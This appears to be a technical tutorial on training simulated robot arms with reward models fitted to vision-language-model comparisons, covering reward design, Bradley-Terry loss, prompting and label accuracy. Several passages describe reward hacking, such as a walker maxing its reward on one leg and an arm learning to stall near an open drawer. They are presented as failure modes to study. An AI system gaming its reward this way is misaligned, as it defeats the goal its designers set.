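# Training robots on a reward model learned from AI preference labels

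## Reward functions in robot learning and the use of AI judges

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot acts, a program scores the result with a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to collect more reward. For many useful tasks, nobody knows how to write a good scoring program. One alternative is to have an AI system judge the results. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, receives two pictures or videos of the robot and a written goal, and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A smaller network, the reward model, learns from many such answers to score any picture, and the robot trains on those scores.

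### Learning to open a drawer

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) contains 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm, one of which is to pull open a drawer. At every time step, the simulator sends the learner a state, here a list of 39 numbers. They give the position of the gripper and how far it is open, the position and orientation of the drawer handle, the same measurements from the previous step, and the handle's target position. The learner sends back an action of four numbers. Three move the gripper, and the fourth sets the force of its fingers. The policy is the function that chooses the action from the state, and training changes this function.

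After each action the simulator returns the next state and a reward. An attempt (an episode) lasts 500 steps, and the policy should do well over all of them, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 now. An arm that opens the drawer early and keeps it open earns more than one that opens it at the last moment.

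Because experience is hard to collect, many methods store and reuse it. Each step goes into a replay buffer as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The algorithm trains on random batches from the buffer, including steps taken by much older versions of the policy. This is called off-policy learning; on-policy methods need fresh experience for every update. The off-policy method that matters most here is soft actor-critic (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). It trains a critic to estimate the return that follows an action, and an actor, the policy, to favour actions with high estimates. It also adds a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the arm trying new movements.

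### Why the reward is hard to write

The simplest reward for the drawer is the success check, which gives 1 when the handle is within 3 centimetres of its target and 0 otherwise. This reward is accurate, but an untrained arm moves more or less at random, and it has to find the handle, catch it and pull it out before it receives a single 1. Until then every record in the buffer has a reward of zero, so the critic cannot learn to rate a near miss above a hopeless attempt. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that such sparse rewards are often not enough to train a successful policy. A richer signal on real robots may need extra hardware, and they list accelerometers that detect a door opening and thermal cameras that detect pouring.

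The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives partial credit along the way. For the drawer, Yu and colleagues use

$$r = 5\,L(\text{handle to target}) + 5\,L(\text{gripper to handle}),$$

where $L$ equals 1 when the distance is within a small tolerance and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance grows. The maximum is 10. The second term is there to lead the gripper to the handle, and it does, but it goes on paying afterwards. An arm that takes hold of the handle and never pulls collects at least 5 points per step, or half the maximum. A wide-open drawer with the gripper drawn well back also scores a little over 5. The formula therefore rates these two situations about equally, although one passes the success check and the other fails it, and a person looking at two photographs would not hesitate.

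The behaviour that scores best under this formula still opens the drawer, and Yu and colleagues report that soft actor-critic learned all 50 of their tasks at least to some degree. In *Meta-World+*, a later, standardised edition of the suite, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe two generations of hand-made rewards. For the first, the designers wrote one formula for a pick-and-place task and cut it down for the others, but on some tasks optimising these rewards never produced a high success rate. For the second, they wrote 50 mostly separate formulas. They wanted each task to be learnable, no motion to be an obvious product of the reward, and all the rewards to have a similar scale, and they found these aims hard to meet together. When a task would not train, they could add terms to its formula until a standard algorithm learned it.

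The choice of reward formula makes a large difference. McLean and colleagues trained a multi-task method called PaCo on ten tasks, and it succeeded 26% of the time with the first set of rewards and 74% with the second. Published Meta-World results use both sets, so older scores can't be safely compared. The rewards also have to be retuned for a new robot. For *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), researchers moved the suite to a different arm, the Franka Panda, and retuned the reward for every task to keep it solvable.

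A reward can also train a robot effectively but favour the wrong behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-made reward and found that it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Raising the reward without achieving the goal is called reward hacking, and it also happens with learned rewards.

### From human comparisons to AI comparisons

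People can usually recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method based on this. It gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and said that one was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. A network learned a reward that matched these answers, and the policy trained on that reward while more comparisons came in. The method used comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons.

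In eight simulated robot tasks, the method performed almost as well with 700 human comparisons per task as with the true reward. The human results come from a single run per task, so they provide little information about how much the outcome varies. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

That was still a lot of human attention for one skill, and PEBBLE was designed to learn more from each answer. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy learning because their reward model kept changing during training, which made previously stored rewards out of date. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues kept past experience in a replay buffer and recomputed every stored reward whenever the reward model changed. This relabelling made soft actor-critic usable with a learned reward. They also let the robot explore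 before asking the first question, so that the early clips showed something worth comparing.

On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the simulator's ground-truth reward. The judge in those runs was a scripted oracle, a program that labels pairs from that same reward and so never contradicts it. In other runs, Lee and colleagues judged the pairs themselves, and 200 of their comparisons were enough to teach the walker to use both legs.

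The idea of replacing the human judge came from work on chatbots. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced a technique they called "RL from AI Feedback". They gave a language model two replies to a harmful request and asked which was better according to a human-written principle, drawn from a list of roughly ten. The model's answers replaced human labels for harmlessness, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

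Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used AI preference labels to train an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game that prints short text messages about events on some of its screens. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of these messages, trained a reward model on its choices, and then trained the agent on the learned reward. Although the agent never received the game score, it ended with a higher score than an agent trained directly on the score.

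The sparse-reward tasks are more informative for robotics. When the game gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents trained on that reward alone had a success rate of zero, while agents with the learned reward made real progress. But NetHack generates text captions as it runs, whereas a robot's camera provides only images, and some of what it records, such as a folded cloth, is hard to describe in words.

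Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, removed the need for captions by having a VLM compare images directly. They tested seven simulated tasks, including the drawer task, with five training runs each. The reward model took images as input, while the policy took the simulator's state values. Their method beat four other ways of getting a reward from pretrained models on every task where they compared them. On six of the seven tasks, it also matched or beat the same procedure with a scripted oracle as the judge. The VLMs were Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, both long since superseded.

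The practical reason to use an AI judge is the time that human labeling takes. A single run on the drawer task could use up to 20,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and at that rate a person would need about 17 to 28 hours to label all 20,000.

Two features of the set-up made the Meta-World tasks easier. Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object, which removes much of the search that makes a sparse reward hard to learn from, and they made the robot transparent in the images so that the VLM could focus on the object.

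The scripted oracle is an imperfect benchmark for VLM labels. In the Sweep Into task, where the arm must sweep a cube into a hole, the policy trained on VLM labels did better than the one trained on oracle labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the hand-written reward, which rewards grasping the cube although a push is enough. The formula that Yu and colleagues give supports this explanation, because every term depends on how well the gripper encloses the cube until the cube is within 5 centimetres of its target. Labels that follow this reward exactly will therefore sometimes favour a good grip over a cube nearer the hole.

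### The simulated test suites

Three suites of simulated tasks recur in this research:

- Meta-World supplies the drawer and 49 other tasks for a single arm, each with a hand-made reward and a separate success check.
- *SoftGym* (2020) covers objects that change shape, and Wang and colleagues took their cloth-folding, rope-straightening and water-carrying tasks from it.
- *LIBERO* (2023) has 130 tasks in four groups, which test what a robot carries over from one task to the next, and *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) adds that each comes with a language instruction and demonstrations by people steering the robot.

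### The pipeline in five steps

Methods differ in the details, but for the drawer the work goes like this:

1. **Collect behaviour.** The current policy moves the arm, and the program stores every step in the replay buffer and the camera images beside it.
2. **Label pairs.** The program picks two segments, which may be anything from single images to whole videos, and the VLM answers which one better meets the goal "to open the drawer". Its answer is an AI preference label. If it sees no difference or cannot tell (an abstention), the pair yields no label. A query budget caps the number of questions in a run.
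3. **Train the reward model.** The network adjusts its scores until the preferred segment of each pair tends to get the higher one. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in scores into a probability of preference.
4. **Train the policy.** The program relabels the replay buffer with the new rewards, and soft actor-critic or a similar algorithm improves the policy on them.
5. **Test by ground truth.** The simulator's own check, which the policy never trains on, counts how often the drawer really ends up open. This share is the success rate, and researchers repeat the whole run from several random starting points, or seeds, to see how much it varies.

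The first four steps form a loop. In the drawer experiment, Wang and colleagues asked for 40 new comparisons after every 4,000 simulator steps. The steps repeat because an improving policy reaches situations that the early comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and in the video game Pong this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score.

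## Asking a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal

A vision-language model can turn a picture of a robot into a training signal in several ways. It can measure how well the picture matches a caption, give it a raw score, assign it a rating such as "good" or "bad", write a program that computes a reward, or choose between two pictures. Most work that followed Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments has kept the choice between two pictures. There are good reasons to prefer this method to caption matching and raw scores, but much weaker reasons to prefer it to ratings and programs.

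### Matching a picture to a caption

The cheapest signal comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and the other does the same for a text. Training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as a reward without any further training. If $x$ is the vector of the current image and $g$ the vector of the goal text, the reward is

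$$R = \frac{x \cdot g}{\|x\|\,\|g\|},$$

which grows as the two vectors come to point the same way.

A picture of a standing robot already matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" to some degree, because both contain a humanoid robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer a refinement with a second, neutral caption, "a humanoid robot". With all vectors scaled to length 1, and $L$ the line through the neutral vector and the goal vector, the reward becomes

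$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(x) + (1-\alpha)\,x - g\bigr\|^2 .$$

The projection keeps only the part of the image that is relevant to the difference between the two captions. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the plain formula, and most values between 0 and 1 worked better than 0 or 1.

With the plain formula, a human rater judged that a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not detect such small differences. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, and its success rate with the other three was zero.

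CLIP has done badly on robot arms. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their seven tasks, it solved only the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, used CLIP scores to order 100 pairs of images from the drawer task and got 7 pairs right. Guessing would get about 50, so CLIP consistently scored the wrong image higher. CLIP models in the same size class as theirs had also failed at kneeling, and a larger one might do better.

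### Scores and ratings

A VLM can also score an image directly. Wang and colleagues built a baseline in which the VLM gave each image a score from 0 to 1 and a reward model learned to predict that score, using as many VLM questions as the comparison method. On Open Drawer, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout an expert demonstration. They think most of the scores collected in training were 0, so the network minimized its error by always predicting 0.

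The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it defined a score of 1 as the goal achieved but left scores between 0 and 1 undefined. A drawer that is a quarter open does not meet the goal, so 0 is a fair answer, but scoring this way gives the same sparse reward that a success check already provides. A prompt that defined scores for partial progress might have worked better.

Whenever the VLM answers a comparison, it picks one image as closer to the goal, so the reward model cannot fit the labels by giving every image the same score. Two images of an almost closed drawer still give a usable label if the drawer is open slightly further in one and the VLM can see the difference.

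In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that each comparison provides little information and requires the VLM to process two images. They also argue that when the images are equally good or bad, the VLM may report a difference that isn't there, and if it abstains, the question yields no label. Their method has the VLM rate a single image as Bad, Average or Good, so every question yields a label.

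Their first attempts had much the same problem as the raw scores. Early in training, nearly every image is rated Bad, and the reward model drifted towards predicting Bad for everything. They corrected this by drawing every training batch from all the rating classes and giving rare ratings more weight. They also switched to a training loss that tolerates wrong labels better, which helped most.

In Meta-World, ratings did about as well as comparisons on the drawer task and better on Sweep Into and Soccer, with 10,000 questions per task and three runs per method. The gap was widest in ALFRED, where the comparison method learned almost nothing. ALFRED is a simulated household, and its 20 tasks shared 1,500 questions, or 75 each.

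This is the best evidence against comparisons, but the two methods were not tested on quite equal terms. Luu and colleagues could not reproduce the published Soccer result for comparisons and got a lower one. The goal wordings also differed. For Sweep Into, the comparison prompt was about the distance between the cube and the hole, while the rating prompt was about placing the cube on the hole.

Ratings also require choosing the number of levels. Two levels worked best for Sweep Into, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer. Four levels gave worse results on both tasks. When Luu and colleagues gave the VLM the same images ten times, some ratings changed even though its randomness setting was zero. Among images rated Good or Bad, the ratings agreed with the success check 90% of the time on Sweep Into, but only 65% on the drawer and 67% on Soccer.

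### Programs, checklists and rankings

A VLM can also write the reward as a program, for example one that rewards the robot for moving its gripper closer to a handle. The program takes almost no compute to run, but it needs the positions of the gripper and handle as inputs. This suits opening a drawer much better than handling a cloth, whose shape depends on the positions of many points.

VLM-written programs are competitive with VLM image comparisons when positions are available. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on six Meta-World tasks. On average, policies that used VLM-written programs performed about as well as those that used VLM comparisons of randomly chosen images. SPEAR itself combines the two methods, first using a rough program to get the arm to approach and touch the right object, then switching to a reward model learned from comparisons.

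Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs*, replaced comparisons with a checklist. At the start of an episode, the VLM splits the task into subgoals, such as "red cube in red bowl", and marks each as met or unmet. It also writes functions that give an object's possible positions when a subgoal is met and when it is unmet. A tracking program then follows the objects through the video, and a statistical filter updates the checklist without querying the VLM again. In four simulated tasks with several subgoals each, comparisons did poorly in one simulator and gave more variable results than the checklist in the other.

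Zhao and colleagues suggest that the robot's discrete actions made comparison harder. The tasks may also have contributed. If one image shows the red cube in place and the other shows the green cube in place, neither is clearly closer to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes more generally that comparisons become ambiguous when several aspects of a task compete.

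A smaller change is to show the VLM more images and ask for a ranking. One ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested rankings of three, four and five images on three Meta-World tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and five seeds per method. On the drawer task, no ranking method beat the pairwise methods. On Door Close, every ranking method had a higher average success rate than the pairwise methods, but the standard errors were 13 to 22 percentage points. These results give little reason to switch from pairs to rankings, although a ranking yields more comparisons per call.

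### The two-stage prompt

Wang and colleagues put each comparison to the VLM in two calls:

1. **Analyse.** The VLM receives both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in achieving the goal, here "to open the drawer". It answers in free text.
2. **Label.** A new call repeats the questions and adds the text from the first call, but leaves out the images. The VLM replies 0 if the first image better achieves the goal, 1 if the second does, and -1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference.

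A reply of -1 means the VLM abstained. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) supports discarding such pairs, because its policies did better when trained without the pairs that the VLM had called equal.

Because the labelling call contains only text, a language model without vision could handle it. But without the images, the model can't correct mistakes in the description. If the analysis wrongly describes a closed drawer as slightly open, the label will be based on that description.

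The template is the same for every task, and a user changes only the goal phrase. For Sweep Into, the phrase was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". Stating the goal as a distance lets the VLM rank two images even when the cube is not in the hole in either. For a drawer on a real robot, Luu and colleagues asked for it to be open until a green line was fully visible, which gave the VLM a definite visual cue to check.

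To see whether the separate analysis was worth a second call, Wang and colleagues put the same questions and the request for a label into a single prompt. Success fell on three of the four tasks they tried. That was with a VLM from 2023, and Katkuri and colleagues' more recent results are less clear. They compared a one-call prompt that asked directly for the better image with the two-call version:

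| Task | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 89% ± 5.1 | 92% ± 4.9 |
| Door Close | 39% ± 20.5 | 39% ± 16.2 |
| Button Press | 38% ± 15.9 | 28% ± 12.3 |

The figures are average success rates over five seeds, with standard errors. They show no consistent benefit from the second call, although this much variation could easily obscure a moderate benefit or harm. The second call doubles the number of calls per run from 728 to 1,456. With a recent model, one call is a reasonable starting point.

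### Preparing the images

The published results also depend on carefully prepared images. Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in their Meta-World images and moved the camera so that the object sat near the centre. Luu and colleagues also removed the arm from their simulated images, as did Katkuri and colleagues.

Making the arm invisible in the images keeps it from blocking the view of the drawer, but also hides its position. A closed drawer then looks the same whether the gripper is touching the handle or is at the far side of the table. The VLM has no basis for preferring the first, so its labels cannot teach the arm to reach for the handle. Starting the gripper close to the object, as Wang and colleagues did, makes this problem much less serious.

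Making the arm transparent is easy in a simulator. For real robots, Wang and colleagues suggest inpainting, in which software paints over the arm with a plausible background.

The camera view matters even when the robot stays in the picture. In the kneeling experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues got 36% success with the simulator's default look, 91% with more realistic colours and textures, and 100% after they also moved the camera. A fixed camera can also hide which image is closer to the goal, because a flat image loses depth. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that some pairs may therefore be impossible to label correctly, however good the VLM is.

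Katkuri and colleagues needed several trials and camera settings to find tasks that worked, and report that the VLMs they tried struggled with scenes involving grasping. Their three tasks are therefore a favourable sample, and success on them is weak evidence that the method would work in cluttered scenes or on tasks that need a delicate grip.

The choice of VLM can depend on the task too. Gemini-Pro labelled most tasks well enough for Wang and colleagues but did poorly on folding a cloth. They switched to GPT-4V for that task, and performance improved a great deal. GPT-4V's usage limits restricted them to 500 comparisons there.

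A model that fails in one set-up may still be useful in another. Katkuri and colleagues got no successful policy from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, in a preliminary test on a simulated reaching task. Wu and colleagues used the same model to judge three tasks on a real robot, and the robot learned all three. Their system also used a different prompt, selected its questions and started with a program-written reward, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

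### When the order of the images changes the answer

Wu and colleagues began with the two-stage prompt above and found two faults in it. The VLM showed position bias: its answer depended partly on the order of the images, and it often favoured the second. It also mixed up the two images, attributing details of one to the other. In the drawer task, for example, it could say that the closed drawer had the gap visible in the picture of the open one.

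Position bias also occurs with images other than robot pictures. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models, including GPT-4o, changed their answers when the images were shuffled in questions whose correct answers do not depend on image order.

The bias may also explain some odd results in Chen and colleagues' test of label accuracy. For each of ten tasks, they prepared 100 image pairs, with each of the two labels correct for half the pairs. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored between 70% and 91%, with 84% on the drawer. Gemma-3-12b, a smaller open model, scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did so on five. A model that gave the same answer to every pair would also score exactly 50%. Chen and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, but it is more plausible than guessing, which would rarely produce exactly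 50% so many times.

If a program shuffles each pair before asking, position bias adds errors without favouring any particular behaviour of the robot. The errors still waste questions and make the labels less reliable. Asking in both orders and keeping only the answers that agree can catch them. Chen and colleagues applied this check to a small network, trained on VLM labels, that compared the current image with an earlier one. Without the check, performance dropped on several tasks. Applying the check to the VLM itself would double the number of calls.

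Wu and colleagues instead prompt the VLM to analyse each image separately, so that details of one do not affect the description of the other. The VLM then compares the two analyses step by step, under instructions to be conservative and abstain when the evidence is weak. They report that this largely removed both faults and made learning possible where the original prompt had failed. They do not report how often answers depended on image order before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

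### Abstention, accuracy and visual difference

Two images that show similar progress towards the goal are hard for anyone to rank. Wang and colleagues checked their VLM's labels against the simulator and grouped the pairs by how much the two images differed in progress. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, and errors and abstentions became rarer. On every task the VLM gave more correct labels than incorrect ones.

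Wu and colleagues measured the same relationship with five newer open models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL families. They took pairs of frames from a single demonstration of each task and varied the number of frames between them. The accuracy figures count only the pairs that the VLM answered:

| Frames apart | Abstention, all tasks | Accuracy, all tasks | Abstention, drawer | Accuracy, drawer |
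|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 61.6% | 79.6% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 49.2% | 91.3% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 29.5% | 100.0% |
| Over 30 | 28.3% | 99.7% | 11.6% | 99.4% |

Out of 100 pairs at the smallest gap, the model gave no answer for about 76, a correct answer for 14 and a wrong one for 10. So even with a cautious prompt, many of the labels for the closest pairs were wrong. At gaps above 30, almost every answer was correct.

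The averages somewhat overstate the fall in abstention, because the bottom row covers only two of the four tasks, the drawer and Button Press. For those two tasks, abstention fell from about 69% at the smallest gap to 28% at the largest. Accuracy rose just as steeply for these two tasks as for all four.

The test measures how well the model can put frames of a successful demonstration in time order. In a demonstration the robot moves fairly steadily towards the goal, so the later frame is nearly always closer to it. Wu and colleagues do not state whether they shuffled the frames. If the later frame always came second, a model biased towards the second image would have looked more accurate than it was.

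Images in a learning robot's replay buffer are less orderly than those in a demonstration. Early in training, the robot may push the drawer shut again or knock a ball away from the goal. Images taken far apart in time can show equal progress, and images that look very different may differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. The two images may also come from different attempts, each partly successful in a different way. Demonstrations contain few such pairs, so the accuracy above 99% at large gaps probably overstates how accurate labels collected during training would be.

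Accuracy was lower in tests on other data. Chen and colleagues measured 84% for Gemini-2.0-Flash on the drawer, and *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* found that 20 to 30% of VLM labels were wrong on some tasks. These studies used different models, prompts and image pairs, any of which could contribute to the gap between their results and those of Wu and colleagues.

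The VLM also abstained often during training. When Wu and colleagues trained a robot on the drawer task with randomly chosen pairs, the VLM abstained on 55.5% of them. Reaching a 30% success rate took 1,640 questions, of which 729 produced a label. At about 30 seconds per question, this took 13.6 hours, more than half of it spent on pairs that got no label. SPEAR, which predicts which pairs the VLM will be able to label before asking about them, cut abstention to 29.6%.

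## Training a reward model on the comparisons

The reward model converts the VLM's answers about pairs into a score for every image, including the many that were never compared. Most of this work fits the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for calculating ratings from pairwise contests. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

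### The probability and the loss

Bradley-Terry gives each competitor a positive strength $w$ and assumes that A beats B with probability $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$. A network's output can be negative, so the strength of a segment is $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the sum of the rewards that the network gives to the steps in the segment. For a single image, $R$ is just the reward of that image. This gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}} .$$

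Only the difference between the two sums matters. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead.

Training also needs a measure of how badly these predictions fit the labels. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is

$$\ell = -\ln P(\text{picked} \succ \text{other}),$$

where "picked" is the segment that the VLM chose. A confident, correct prediction has a loss near 0. A network that gives every image the same score has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ on every pair, which is a useful number to remember when reading a training log.

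Suppose image A shows a half-open drawer and the network scores it 0.4, while image B shows a closed drawer and scores -0.2. The difference is 0.6, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6}} = 0.646, \qquad \ell = -\ln 0.646 = 0.437$$

if the VLM picks A. The gradient shows how the loss responds to each score:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_A} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_B} = 1-P .$$

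Training moves the scores against the gradient, which raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient has a magnitude of 0.354 for each score, and it shrinks toward zero as $P$, the probability the network assigns to the right answer, approaches 1.

If the VLM instead picks the closed drawer, the loss rises to 1.037, because the network gave that outcome a probability of only 0.354. The push is 0.646 in the opposite direction. In this example, a label that contradicts the network moves it almost twice as hard as one that agrees. This corrects the network's mistakes quickly, but when the network already has a pair in the correct order, a wrong label also moves it more than a right one would.

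Training on each comparison adjusts the weights that the network uses to score every image. Raising the score of one image of a half-open drawer therefore also raises the scores of similar images, so the network can learn to score hundreds of thousands of images from a few thousand labels.

The formula has no outcome for a draw. When Christiano and colleagues' human judges called two clips equally good, the loss counted half a vote for each, which pulls the two scores together. When the judges could not compare the clips, the pair was left out. Wang and colleagues' prompt uses the reply -1 for both cases. Their program discards every pair with that reply, which loses the information from the pairs that really are equal.

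### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 5 to every reward the network produces leaves the difference between the two images in a pair unchanged, so every predicted probability also stays the same. The same holds for longer segments if the two have equal length.

Adding a constant to every score does no harm when all episodes last equally long, as in Meta-World, because every attempt's total changes by the same amount. It matters when the episode ends on success, as it might on a real robot. Suppose a nearly open drawer scores 0.5 per step, and a fully open one scores 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the drawer nearly open forever earns $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, while finishing earns 1, so the arm learns to stall. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves every comparison the same, but waiting now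 earns -50 and finishing earns 0, so the arm learns to finish.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show the same reversal in a grid world where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. Shifting that reward to +1 makes the best policy avoid the goal. They report that the problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments, and suspect that it partly explains why researchers often force all episodes to the same length. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have a mean of zero. This fixes the zero point, but not necessarily at a level that prevents the problem. A nearly open drawer is better than the average image, so a robot would still get a positive reward for waiting there.

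The spacing between scores is also less certain than their order. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, because it gains 0.5 on average, but it loses 0.5 on average if the prize is 9. In both cases the prize ranks above the safe outcome and the safe outcome ranks above the loss, so a labeller that never errs would give the same labels.

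The Bradley-Terry model estimates the spacing between rewards from inconsistency in the labels. If labels favour A over B in 80% of many similar pairs, the best-fitting reward difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If they favour A every time, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference is best. VLM labels are most consistent for images that look very different, so for those pairs the spacing depends largely on the network's design.

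### The reward model in RL-VLM-F

For the Meta-World tasks and the pole on a cart, Wang and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network as the reward model. It slides small filters across the picture to detect edges and shapes, then combines the results into one number. The layer sizes listed by Chen and colleagues, who reran the method, add up to roughly 100,000 adjustable weights, compared with billions in a VLM. For cloth, rope and water, whose appearance varies more, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network with about 11 million weights.

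The reward model is an ensemble of three such networks, an idea taken from PEBBLE. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar images, and averaging their scores cancels out some of those mistakes.

The policy takes the simulator's state as input, so it does not have to locate the drawer in an image. Only the reward model uses images, so the reward can depend only on what they show. When the arm is transparent in the images, the critic has to learn from experience which arm movements come before images with a higher reward.

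The reward model can use a different kind of input from the one the AI labeler sees. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to pull a sleeve onto an arm. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of ordinary images, but the reward model and the policy both used the matching point clouds, which are sets of 3D points from a depth camera. In tests on a robot arm standing in for a human limb, the sleeve covered 83% of the arm on average, compared with 32% for a policy trained to imitate the same recordings.

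The last step in each of Wang and colleagues' networks is the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1. Two images can therefore differ by at most 2, and this limits what the network can express about a single-image pair:

$$P_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = 0.881, \qquad \ell_{\min} = -\ln 0.881 = 0.127 .$$

The network cannot predict the right answer with more than 88.1% confidence, even when it compares a closed drawer with a fully open one, so the training loss cannot fall below about 0.13. The same limit prevents any single wrong label from producing a loss above 2.13. Christiano and colleagues built in a similar limit by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

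The cap also compresses the reward scale. If ten evenly spaced stages of the drawer's travel have rewards spread evenly from -1 to 1, neighbouring stages differ by 0.22. The network then assigns the correct order of two neighbouring stages a probability of only 0.56, even if the labels for those stages are always correct. The rewards still rank the stages correctly, but each centimetre of progress adds only a little reward.

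This limit mostly disappears with longer segments, because their rewards add up. Over ten steps the sums can differ by 20, which allows a probability of almost exactly 1. So the limit is largely a side effect of using an output layer designed for longer clips on single-image segments.

### Single images and video segments

Wang and colleagues used one-image segments throughout, which is still common. Chen and colleagues chose single images in 2026 because they consider VLMs less reliable with several images or video in complex scenes, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* also uses single images. Christiano and colleagues had found that short clips worked better for human judges, who compared them almost as fast as single states and gave significantly more helpful answers.

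A single image is enough when the goal is an arrangement of objects. It is a poor basis for judging how the robot got there:

| Part of the goal | One image | Video segment |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | Visible | Visible if the segment reaches the end |
| Path taken | Only if it leaves a trace, such as a toppled cup | Visible if the chosen frames catch it |
| Speed or gentleness | Not visible, apart from motion blur | Visible if the time between frames is known |
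| Spills | Visible while the liquid stays in view | Visible as they happen |
| Order of steps | Only if the order changes the result | Visible |

For the water-carrying task, Wang and colleagues described the goal as moving the container close to a red circle "without causing too many water droplets to spill". A VLM can check for spills from one image because the droplets remain in the scene, but it cannot tell whether the robot carried the container smoothly. Single-image rewards indirectly favour speed, because early success gives a higher return, but they cannot favour a slow, careful pull.

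Giving the VLM a video is not enough if the reward model still scores each frame separately and adds up the scores, because the order of the frames then has no effect. For example, three frames of a drawer might score -0.5 (closed), 0 (half open) and 0.5 (open). The frames show the drawer opening when played forwards and closing when played backwards, but both sums are 0, so the predicted probability that the opening video is better is 0.5. The loss on this pair stays at 0.693 however many times the VLM labels the opening video as better.

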